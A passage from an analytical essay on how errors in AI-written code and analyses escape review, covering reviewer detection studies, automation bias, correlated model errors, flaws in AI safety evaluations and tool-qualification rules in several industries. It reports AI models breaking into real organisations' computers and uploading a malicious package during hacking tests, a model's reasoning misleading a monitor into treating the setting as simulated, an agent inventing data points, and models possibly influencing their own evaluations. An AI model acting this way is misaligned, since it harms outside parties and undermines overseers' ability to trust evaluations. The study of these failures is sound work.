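Deloitte replied in the same correspondence that the corrections don't affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, because formatting a citation doesn't alter a finished analysis. But if the findings stand without the references, the references weren't supporting them. The journalist pointed out that the report had used one real article, under a false title, to justify principles for designing the system, although the article is mainly an argument against excessive conditions on welfare. Deloitte's chief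 risk officer directed a full review in September, yet the department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections. Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the report's web page, doesn't describe those corrections.

Deloitte had also used a ChatGPT-based tool, with the department's consent, to help analyse the welfare system's code. Any reader with a library catalogue can discover that a cited book is fake, but almost no outsider could find a mistake in the code analysis, even though such a mistake would matter far more.

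These cases are a poor basis for estimating $c$ because errors that reviewers catch don't make the news. They do show that the existence of a review step is little evidence that anyone compared the output with an independent source.

### AI-written code and published results

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case in which AI-written analysis code changed a published scientific result. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The file-order error in the chemistry scripts took five years to surface, and AI agents have been writing much of researchers' code for less time than that. Bhave and colleagues note that scientists mostly don't acknowledge in published work that they used AI for code and tests, so readers of a correction may not learn that a model wrote the faulty line.

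Bhave and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Each paper's authors and several reviewers had missed them. These papers are a small share of the several thousand the conference accepts each year, but citations are among the easiest things in a paper to check, and reviewers usually can't see a faulty merge at all.

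EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports on a test of AI agents that produced whole papers. Reviewers found integrity defects in 114 of the 135 papers. The results suggest that reviewers need to check the code and data as well as the final manuscript. They don't show that such defects get through peer review, because nobody had published these papers as ordinary research.

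Mathematics is easier to check than clinical data because readers can examine the proof itself. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them for errors in less than a day. Errors in a clinical dataset would be unlikely to be found that quickly, since very few people could examine the data.

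### How many planted errors people find

Researchers can measure $c$ directly by planting errors and counting the ones reviewers find. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. The students found 63% of the errors working alone, then 83% working in groups of three.

If each student had missed 37% of the errors independently of the others, all three students in a group would have missed only about 5% ($0.37^3$). The groups missed more than three times that share. One likely reason is that some errors are hard for everyone to see, so a third reader helps less than if misses were independent.

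Professionals haven't done much better than students in similar tests. In *An Empirical Study of Spreadsheet Error-Finding Performance* (1993), Dennis Galletta and colleagues tested accountants and business students, who found only a little over half of the planted errors. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily better at finding them.

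Peer reviewers can miss most of the major errors in a medical paper. For *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of several papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of about 2.6 errors in the first paper. They had only the manuscript, as most peer reviewers do, and many may have stopped listing problems once they had enough to recommend rejection.

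These figures cover different tasks, but none supports assuming that one careful reading catches 90% of errors. At Panko's 63% detection rate, 37% of errors get through, almost four times the 10% that a company making that assumption would expect. Experiments may also overstate how many errors reviewers catch at work, because participants who know that a spreadsheet contains errors search harder than an employee who has approved fifty correct scripts in a row.

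Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images like those from an airport baggage scanner. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Suppose reviewers of AI-written scripts behave the same way, and a better model lowers the error rate from 10% to 1%. With the old model, 100 out of 1,000 scripts have errors, and reviewers miss 16 of them. With the new model, ten have errors and reviewers miss three. The number of undetected errors falls by a factor of about five instead of ten. Reading a script isn't the same as scanning an image, so the exact numbers won't apply to scripts.

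### What people do with wrong AI advice

Another difficulty for reviewers of AI output is that the AI has already suggested an answer. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by showing 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
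|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the best group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Companies often assign junior staff to check AI drafts, but on this evidence junior staff are the most likely to accept a mistake.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem with a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet seemed to contain the answer, but a detail in the interviews changed it, and GPT-4 tended to get the problem wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those who also got a short training session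 on using it. On other tasks, which GPT-4 could do well, it made consultants faster and improved their work, but they apparently couldn't tell which kind of task they had.

Training didn't protect doctors in a more recent trial either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with ChatGPT's advice. All had taken a course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Those who received correct advice averaged 84.9%. The others received advice with errors planted in three of the cases and averaged 73.3%.

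Relying on AI is often sensible, though, even if it is sometimes wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) let people consult an assistant while solving reasoning puzzles. Compared with people who had no assistant, these participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when the assistant was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, access to the assistant improves the average score as long as the assistant is right more than 37.5% of the time. But people who follow an assistant's advice whether it is right or wrong are of little use for catching its errors.

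Reviewers may catch more errors if they form their own answer before seeing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) compared two approaches: giving people AI advice with an explanation, and using designs that made them think before relying on the advice, for example by deciding before they saw it. People followed wrong advice less often with the second approach, though they also liked it less. In the anaemia trial, a reviewer could work out the haemoglobin change for five patients from the hospitals' records before opening the AI's script. If one of the five had stopped treatment early, this check would reveal the faulty merge. A reviewer who started with the script might accept the merge because the code looks tidy.

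### Two checks with the same mistake

Double programming avoids the problem of the suggested answer, but it is less effective when both programmers' errors have a common cause. If two programmers independently make a given error in 5% of analyses, both make it in 0.25%. If they use the same language model and half of each one's errors come from it, both make the error in about 2.6% of analyses, so the second program only about halves the rate of undetected errors.

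Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants use a similar calculation for backup equipment. If $p$ is the error rate of each program and $\beta$ the share of errors with a common cause, the chance that both are wrong is about

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With a third program, the exponent becomes 3. The table gives the results for $p = 5\%$.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Two programs both wrong | Three programs all wrong |
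|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

If only a tenth of the errors have a common cause, the risk with two programs is almost three times what it would be if all the errors were independent. If half do, adding a third program reduces the risk by almost nothing. Making the second program more different from the first would help more.

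A less accurate checker can catch more errors if its mistakes are independent of the model's. Suppose a model makes a particular error 2% of the time, and a second run repeats half of those errors. Both runs are then wrong about 1% of the time. If the checker is instead a human programmer who makes the error 5% of the time, independently of the model, both are wrong 0.1% of the time. The programmer loses this advantage by asking the same model for help.

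Human programmers' errors aren't fully independent either. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program. Most of the programs failed on fewer than one in a thousand of the million test inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict. Some of the students had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. A fair comparison with AI therefore has to use the actual overlap between people's errors, rather than assume that two people err independently.

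### How often different models share mistakes

A company that uses models from two developers may still get shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared the errors of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

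Some of this similarity is hard to avoid, because models stop making the unrelated mistakes that weak models make on easy questions as they improve. The remaining errors are on hard or ambiguous questions, a few of which may have wrong answer keys. A wrong key would make two models that are both right appear to share an error.

A $\beta$ of 50% can be roughly checked against *Confident and Wrong*, where GPT-5 and Llama 4 both failed on about half of the bugs on which either failed silently. If the two models failed equally often, each shared about two-thirds of its silent failures with the other. Double programming would still reveal shared failures in which the models gave different wrong results. If they gave the same wrong result in 60% of shared failures, as in the multiple-choice tests, $\beta$ would be about 40%. This is a crude estimate from two unrelated tests of older models, but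 it makes 50% plausible for two models and perhaps optimistic for two runs of the same model.

A different model also can't fix errors that come from outside the model, such as a gap in the specification or a wrong unit in the header of a hospital's file. Finding those errors requires another source of information, such as the hospital's laboratory records.

### AI as the second reviewer

Participants at the Duke meeting proposed supervisory AI agents that would assess the quality of outputs and alert a person when it falls below a threshold, according to Duke Clinical Research Institute. They also proposed sending people the most uncertain outputs. That works only for errors accompanied by signs of uncertainty, and the agent that invented data points for the tritium program expressed no doubt.

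AI reviewers also raise false alarms. In November 2026 a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped to find 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), a computer scientist who works with astronomers, objects in *In defense of astrophysics* that many of these are the AI's own errors. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, checked some of the claims about papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a paper that said its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and the AI's proposed correction relied heavily on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid. The post's headline claim was about 50,000 papers, but most of them had gone through only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism, and the detailed audit covered 659. Durrett doesn't give a rate of false alarms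 for the whole list, and some of the 872 may be real errors.

False alarms are acceptable if they are quick to dismiss. Suppose an AI reviewer reads 1,000 scripts, 20 of which contain a serious error, and flags 16 of those along with 98 good scripts. Only one flag in seven is right, but a person has to read 114 scripts instead of 1,000. If each flag takes a specialist an hour to check, however, as a claim about astrophysics easily could, the flags take nearly three weeks of work, and by the fiftieth false alarm the specialist may have stopped reading carefully. The reviewer also misses four bad scripts, which are likely to include the errors that the reviewing model would have made itself.

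## When AI helps build the tests of AI safety

AI developers decide whether to release a model partly based on test results, and ordinary code processes those results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, describes how such a test runs.

### From test task to safety report

METR's staff first connect the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its work. They try it on a few practice tasks and fix failures that come from the setup rather than the model. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 attempts in all. Each attempt runs in an environment, a computer prepared with what the task needs, and is scored as a pass or a fail. The attempts should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need repairs, so the whole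 process takes at least one to two weeks. Language models and keyword searches help flag attempts in which the model may have cheated. People check those attempts and correct the scores, and an analysis program reduces the scores to a single number.

Companies put such numbers in safety reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long. Specialist teams summarised their results, a separate internal team criticised the summary, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the company's safety policy decided which safeguards the model needed.

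An error anywhere before the summary can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model can solve 120 of 200 hacking challenges, and its developer has promised stricter safeguards for any model that solves more than half. If the grading script rejects a fifth of the correct solutions because they end with an extra space, the model scores 96, or 48%, and the stricter safeguards look unnecessary. In a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, a script that wrongly marks answers as failures would cause a false alarm instead.

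Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and uses the highest score. This protects against an unusually low score from one version, but not against the faulty script, which would grade all of them.

### What developers say about AI's part

In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models". Under time pressure, staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the system that measures it. It doesn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it found no evidence that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals. But it also warns that hurried teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", which can cause errors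 even if the model is well-behaved.

OpenAI similarly used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training and to "diagnose test results and evaluations", according to its *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) points out that other software firms now use AI for much the same things, which is a fair answer to headlines saying that the model had built itself. The work is still not low-risk, because a debugging mistake in a safety evaluation, unlike one in an online shop, can affect a decision about whether a model is safe.

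The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *Claude Opus 4.6*, writing that most of the card is Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. "Most" is hard to verify, and the card also includes trials with human experts and tests by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups.

Some of the most important conclusions in the card didn't depend on automated scores. Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, because the model had already passed most of the automated thresholds. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought it could. A bug in the grading code would have had little effect on that judgment, but 16 opinions are a weak measurement, and nobody can rerun them to look for a mistake.

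Two documents on Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic initially gave to only a few customers, report faults in the process, though neither document's summary attributes them to AI-written code. In the system card, Anthropic writes that late in the evaluation it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and trusting its written reasoning too much. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The company didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks for this model, but considered them evidence of "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

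Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a training error that affected three models, including Opus 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. During training, a program scores a model's output, and the model learns to produce output that scores well. A technical fault gave that program access to about 8% of the model's written reasoning, which it wasn't supposed to have. A model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that looks good, so the reasoning becomes weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. Anyone who relied on these models' written reasoning in a safety assessment therefore had weaker evidence than it seemed.

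Most published corrections are much more routine. By March 2026, Anthropic had changed four scores in the Opus 4.6 system card, none by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Three of the changes came from better detection of cheating. Earlier, Anthropic (2025) corrected figures in a system card four weeks after publishing the right ones in another document.

### Coding tests that rejected correct solutions

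Larger errors have come from the test tasks themselves. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model is given a description of each problem and changes the code to fix it, and hidden tests then check the result. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, with three experts reviewing each one.

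OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82).

| Flaw | Problems (approximate) |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details of the code that the description doesn't mention | 49 |
| The tests check for extra features that the description doesn't mention | 26 |
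| Other | 7 |

In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. An engineer who fixed the problem correctly but chose another name would have failed.

The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the other problems but none of these would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The flawed problems partly explain this slow progress, which a reader could easily have attributed to the limits of AI.

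But a second fault pushed scores up. Every leading model OpenAI examined had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The two faults shift scores in opposite directions, so adding the missing 16 points to an old score would not correct it.

People made these errors, and careful human review missed them. OpenAI uses measurements of coding progress in its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it judges whether a model could cause severe harm. Flawed scores therefore reached the evidence for release decisions, though OpenAI doesn't name a decision that they changed.

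OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved all the sound ones.

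This time AI did much of the checking. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents then investigated. A researcher read the agents' summaries and judged 200 of the tasks to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, forming their own views before seeing the AI's analysis. They judged 249 to be broken. The largest difference was in tests that accept incomplete solutions, which the engineers chose as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An audit by AI alone would therefore have missed many of the faults that make models look better than they are. Neither group looked beyond the filter's 286 tasks, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

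### A mistake in METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length defined by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates it by fitting a curve. If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ the model's time horizon, the predicted chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

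Until 3 March 2026, METR's program also contained a penalty for large values of $\beta$, which made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, this raises the time horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and there are few longer tasks to test it on. The formula gives a horizon of 8 hours with $\beta = 1$, but about 9.3 hours with a flatter curve of $\beta = 0.9$. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

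This was a clear example of a silent error, but it hardly changed the conclusion. METR's confidence intervals often range from half the estimate to twice the estimate, and other choices that METR considers reasonable change the estimate more than the error did. For example, leaving out the publicly available tasks would reduce the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7.

The curve can also give strange results without any bug. When METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. The model's few failures on these short tasks had flattened the curve and raised the estimate. A company that promised to pause at a horizon of 10 hours would therefore pause or continue depending on how a model did on tasks that take a person ten minutes.

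The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR estimates that about 80% of timed human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

### Faults in the software that runs the model

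A test can also go wrong because the model isn't running properly. Serving software loads and runs a model, using many shortcuts to save time and memory. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors in two popular open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, and studied the 70 that developers had resolved. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of reports, was text that looked normal but scored worse on standard tests. The collection includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so it can't show how often evaluations run on faulty software.

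In one case, a fault in vLLM lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 model on a common benchmark by nearly 30%, with no warning. When asked to add up a food order, the model gave a total of $29 when run in a trusted program and $100 when run in vLLM. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before finding the cause, a misuse of the mechanism that limits how far back in a text the model looks.

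Someone who tested Gemma 3 for dangerous abilities on that software could have concluded that it lacked abilities it had. A user with a working copy would then have had a more capable model than the safety report described. METR tries to avoid this problem by looking for a provider that runs open models correctly.

In about half of the cases, developers looked for the cause by comparing the software with another program that ran the same model, a method that resembles double programming. Gu and colleagues built a system of AI agents that automates these comparisons. It identified the cause of 80% of the errors in their test set on the first try, at an average cost of about $30, and found four new errors that developers confirmed. For this kind of fault, AI may well remove more errors from safety tests than it adds.

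### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to get into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the machines online (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

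Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic discovered the incidents only when it reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by then hadn't noticed anything. Testers might have found the fault in seconds by trying to open an outside web page from each test machine before the exercise.

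Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. It also wrote that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". Many light-touch rules rely on the same reasoning, which failed here because nobody had confirmed that the range was closed.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind after further analysis suggested that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. In July the company had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, partly because it wanted to publish quickly. In a later system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing uncertainty after incidents of this kind. The misconfiguration therefore contributed to a change in a safety conclusion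 by exposing behaviour that the company's regular pre-release tests had failed to predict.

An AI error also made the first account incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for transcripts in which a model could have reached the internet, and the agent missed some. Staff found these in August while assembling files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Checking a sample of the roughly 141,000 transcripts in the first review could not have revealed the omission, because the missing transcripts were not among them. Sampling the merged table in the anaemia trial would have failed for the same reason. The fourth incident doesn't appear to be worse than the others, so the omission had less effect on the conclusion than on the number of incidents reported.

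Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test, because a search that caught only 70% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

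Anthropic also tested whether new AI monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. The monitors missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Wrong suggestions similarly misled the radiologists reading breast scans.

### Accidental errors and deliberate influence

The *Alignment Risk Update* covers harm from a model's misaligned actions, such as altering the results of safety research, and explicitly excludes "honest mistakes". The distinction makes sense because the two problems need partly different checks. Accidental errors happen whether or not anyone is checking. A grading script that rejects a fifth of correct answers will do the same in a random sample that a person rechecks, so the sample will give a fair estimate of the error rate. A model that tried to influence its own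 assessment might behave well whenever it recognised a check, so a sample with no errors would be much less informative.

The evidence that Opus 4.6 had no such aims is also partly circular, because some of it came from evaluations that the model had helped to debug. Tests by outside groups reduce this problem if those groups use their own code.

A team that accepts a model's change without understanding it can let a wrong denominator into a safety report, even if the model has good intentions. A person could catch such an error by working out the correct scores for twenty answers without the model's help. This check would also make it harder for a model to influence the results deliberately.

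Reusing old evaluations can spread either kind of error to later models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions Anthropic's decision not to run new tests of catastrophic risks for that model, which Anthropic justified by saying it was no advance on Mythos. The post notes that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos on two biological evaluations. Any grading fault in the earlier tests would also affect the conclusion about the later model.

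### Which rules reach evaluation code

The exemptions in the EU's AI Act and the FDA's draft hardly matter for building AI safety tests, because this work mostly falls outside the rules they modify. The Act separately requires evaluations of the most capable models, but that duty doesn't cover the quality of the scripts used. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs its tests for catastrophic risk, as voluntary. For legal compliance it uses a separate framework, which counts as catastrophic, for example, more than 50 deaths from one incident or a billion dollars of damage. That definition covers harm a model might do and doesn't address how carefully anyone checked the program that scored the model.

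Much therefore depends on what developers choose to check and which outsiders they give access. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It also gave METR access to transcripts and employees for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, had earlier responded to the Opus 4.6 card by calling for "independent third-party evaluators with real authority", whom a company couldn't choose to exclude.

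METR publishes its analysis code and data, which makes its time horizons easier for outsiders to check. Models may be trained on test tasks that are public, so OpenAI now favours privately written ones. But if SWE-bench Verified had been private, fewer people could have noticed that a test required a function name that the task description never gave.

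## Whether tasks can be tiered by use at a bearable cost

Supporters of the use-based view still have to answer the objection that nearly every task feeds into something important, so tiering (sorting uses into levels with stricter or lighter requirements) might put everything in the top level. Aircraft makers face the same difficulty, since every editor, compiler and test program they use contributes something to an aircraft. Aviation, the car industry, banking and government have each decided which tools and calculations to check more thoroughly than others.

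### Aviation's rules for software tools

Makers of aircraft software can follow DO-178C, a standard from the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools developers use to write and test the software. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts the two as one way of complying with its rules, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that a team can rely on it for a particular job in a particular project.

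A team has to qualify a tool only if the tool replaces or shortens a required step and nobody verifies its output. A compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions for the aircraft's computer, could insert an error anywhere. But teams typically don't qualify compilers, because they test the compiled program, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two standards bodies.

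If nobody verifies a tool's output, its tool qualification level (TQL) depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the aircraft software is. TQL-1 is the strictest level, and software level A is the most critical.

| What could go wrong | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool inserts an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
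| The tool misses an error, and the team has dropped another check because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| The tool misses an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. A program that turns diagrams into level A code is TQL-1 if nobody checks the code against the diagrams. A program that checks whether code follows a style standard is TQL-5, because it may miss a problem but can't put one into the aircraft. Most tools are TQL-5, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, and at that level a team doesn't need any records of how the tool's maker built it.

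The middle row of the table is the most relevant to AI reviewers. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) describes aviation's successive checks as filters, each of which should stop some errors. A team that drops another check because it trusts a tool has removed a filter, so the tool needs stronger evidence if the software is critical. Using an AI to read the anaemia trial's scripts in place of a human reader resembles the bottom row. If the company also stops double programming because the AI has read the scripts, the middle row fits better. For the most critical software, the middle row means TQL-4, which requires a description of everything the tool does and details of its architecture. A customer of a commercial language model couldn't supply these.

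A model that writes the trial's merge script belongs in the top row because it can insert an error. Under aviation's approach, though, the company wouldn't have to qualify the model if it verified the script. This supports the argument that a company can check the program instead of the model, but aviation's standard for verification is demanding. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* says the checks have to satisfy every objective that applies to the output, although other tools can do some of the checking. A colleague's quick read of the merge script would fall far short of that standard.

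### Impact and detection in car software

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, also avoids blanket qualification. As itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* explains, a carmaker asks whether a faulty tool could put a safety-relevant error into the car or hide one that is already there. It also asks how likely someone is to prevent or detect the fault. The answers determine a tool confidence level (TCL), and Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* gives the rules:

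- If the tool can't affect safety, it is TCL1.
- If it can, it is TCL1 when confidence in detection is high, TCL2 when it is medium, and TCL3 otherwise.

Only TCL2 and TCL3 tools need further qualification, according to Siemens, which sells software to carmakers. A tool that could cause a crash therefore gets the same treatment as a harmless one if the carmaker is confident of catching its errors. That is reasonable when the confidence comes from thorough tests, but the carmaker could also simply assume it will catch them.

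Confidence that an error will be caught should also depend on the kind of error, since a range check can catch a tenfold unit error but not a missing patient. A company that gave its merge script a single detection rating would have to base that rating on the error it was least likely to notice.

The company could test its detection rating with little effort by putting ten different errors into copies of the script and counting how many its normal checks find. If the checks caught 95% of such errors, they would have only about a 1% chance of missing three or more. A team whose checks missed four would have good reason to stop rating its detection as high.

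### The FDA's grid of influence and consequence

The FDA took the main ideas of its draft's risk rating from ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. The standard was written with physics-based models in mind, such as a simulation of the stress on an implant. Under the draft, a company rates model influence and decision consequence separately on a grid, and the risk rises with either. The FDA may request minimal information for some low-risk models and full details of the design, training data and tests for high-risk ones.

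The AI that checks how full drug vials are is rated medium-risk only because the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. If the manufacturer stopped measuring samples, the AI would become high-risk even with the same software.

The extra measurement can lower the influence rating but not the consequence rating. The FDA wants the consequence rating to reflect how bad a wrong decision would be, regardless of how the company uses the model, so checking for wrong doses doesn't make them count as less serious.

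How much a check should lower the rating depends on which errors it can catch. Suppose the manufacturer measures 20 vials from each batch. If the AI passes a batch in which every vial is underfilled, the measurements will reveal the problem. If only one vial in 1,000 is underfilled, there is a 98% chance that none of the 20 is underfilled. For these rare faults, the AI has much more influence than the draft's rating suggests.

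The FDA's grid is stricter than aviation's rule in one respect. If a second programmer independently reproduced the anaemia trial's main result, aviation's approach might not require the model that wrote the first program to be qualified. Under the grid, the model's low influence would probably reduce the risk only to medium, as it does for the vials. A company following the grid would therefore still test the model to some extent, which makes sense if the model and the second programmer might both misread the same specification.

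### Material models in banks

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance for US banks on the risks of their financial models. The replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't binding.

A bank now judges a model's materiality by its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and the bank might measure it by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose includes whether the bank uses the model to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. The bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material.

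The regulators also want banks to consider models together, because several may depend on shared data or assumptions. The same approach would help with the conversion script that a company uses for 40 trials.

But banks apply these tests only to what the guidance defines as a model. The definition excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets" and rule-based software that uses no statistical, economic or financial theory. It would exclude a script that converts haemoglobin units, and probably the spreadsheet average in which Reinhart and Rogoff left out five countries. The regulators grade models by use, but only after excluding some calculations by type, which leaves the same gap as in the rules on operational tasks.

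The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. In November 2026 one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of them. OCC (2026) suggests classifying a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the AI, and how much human oversight there is, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

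That comparison is sound as long as the drafts stay unimportant. The OCC prepared the framework itself with AI assistance, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text. If a mistake had remained in the description of a control, examiners could have repeated it at many banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework doesn't set expectations for banks. The framework therefore offers little evidence yet about what banks would do.

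### Business-critical analysis in the UK government

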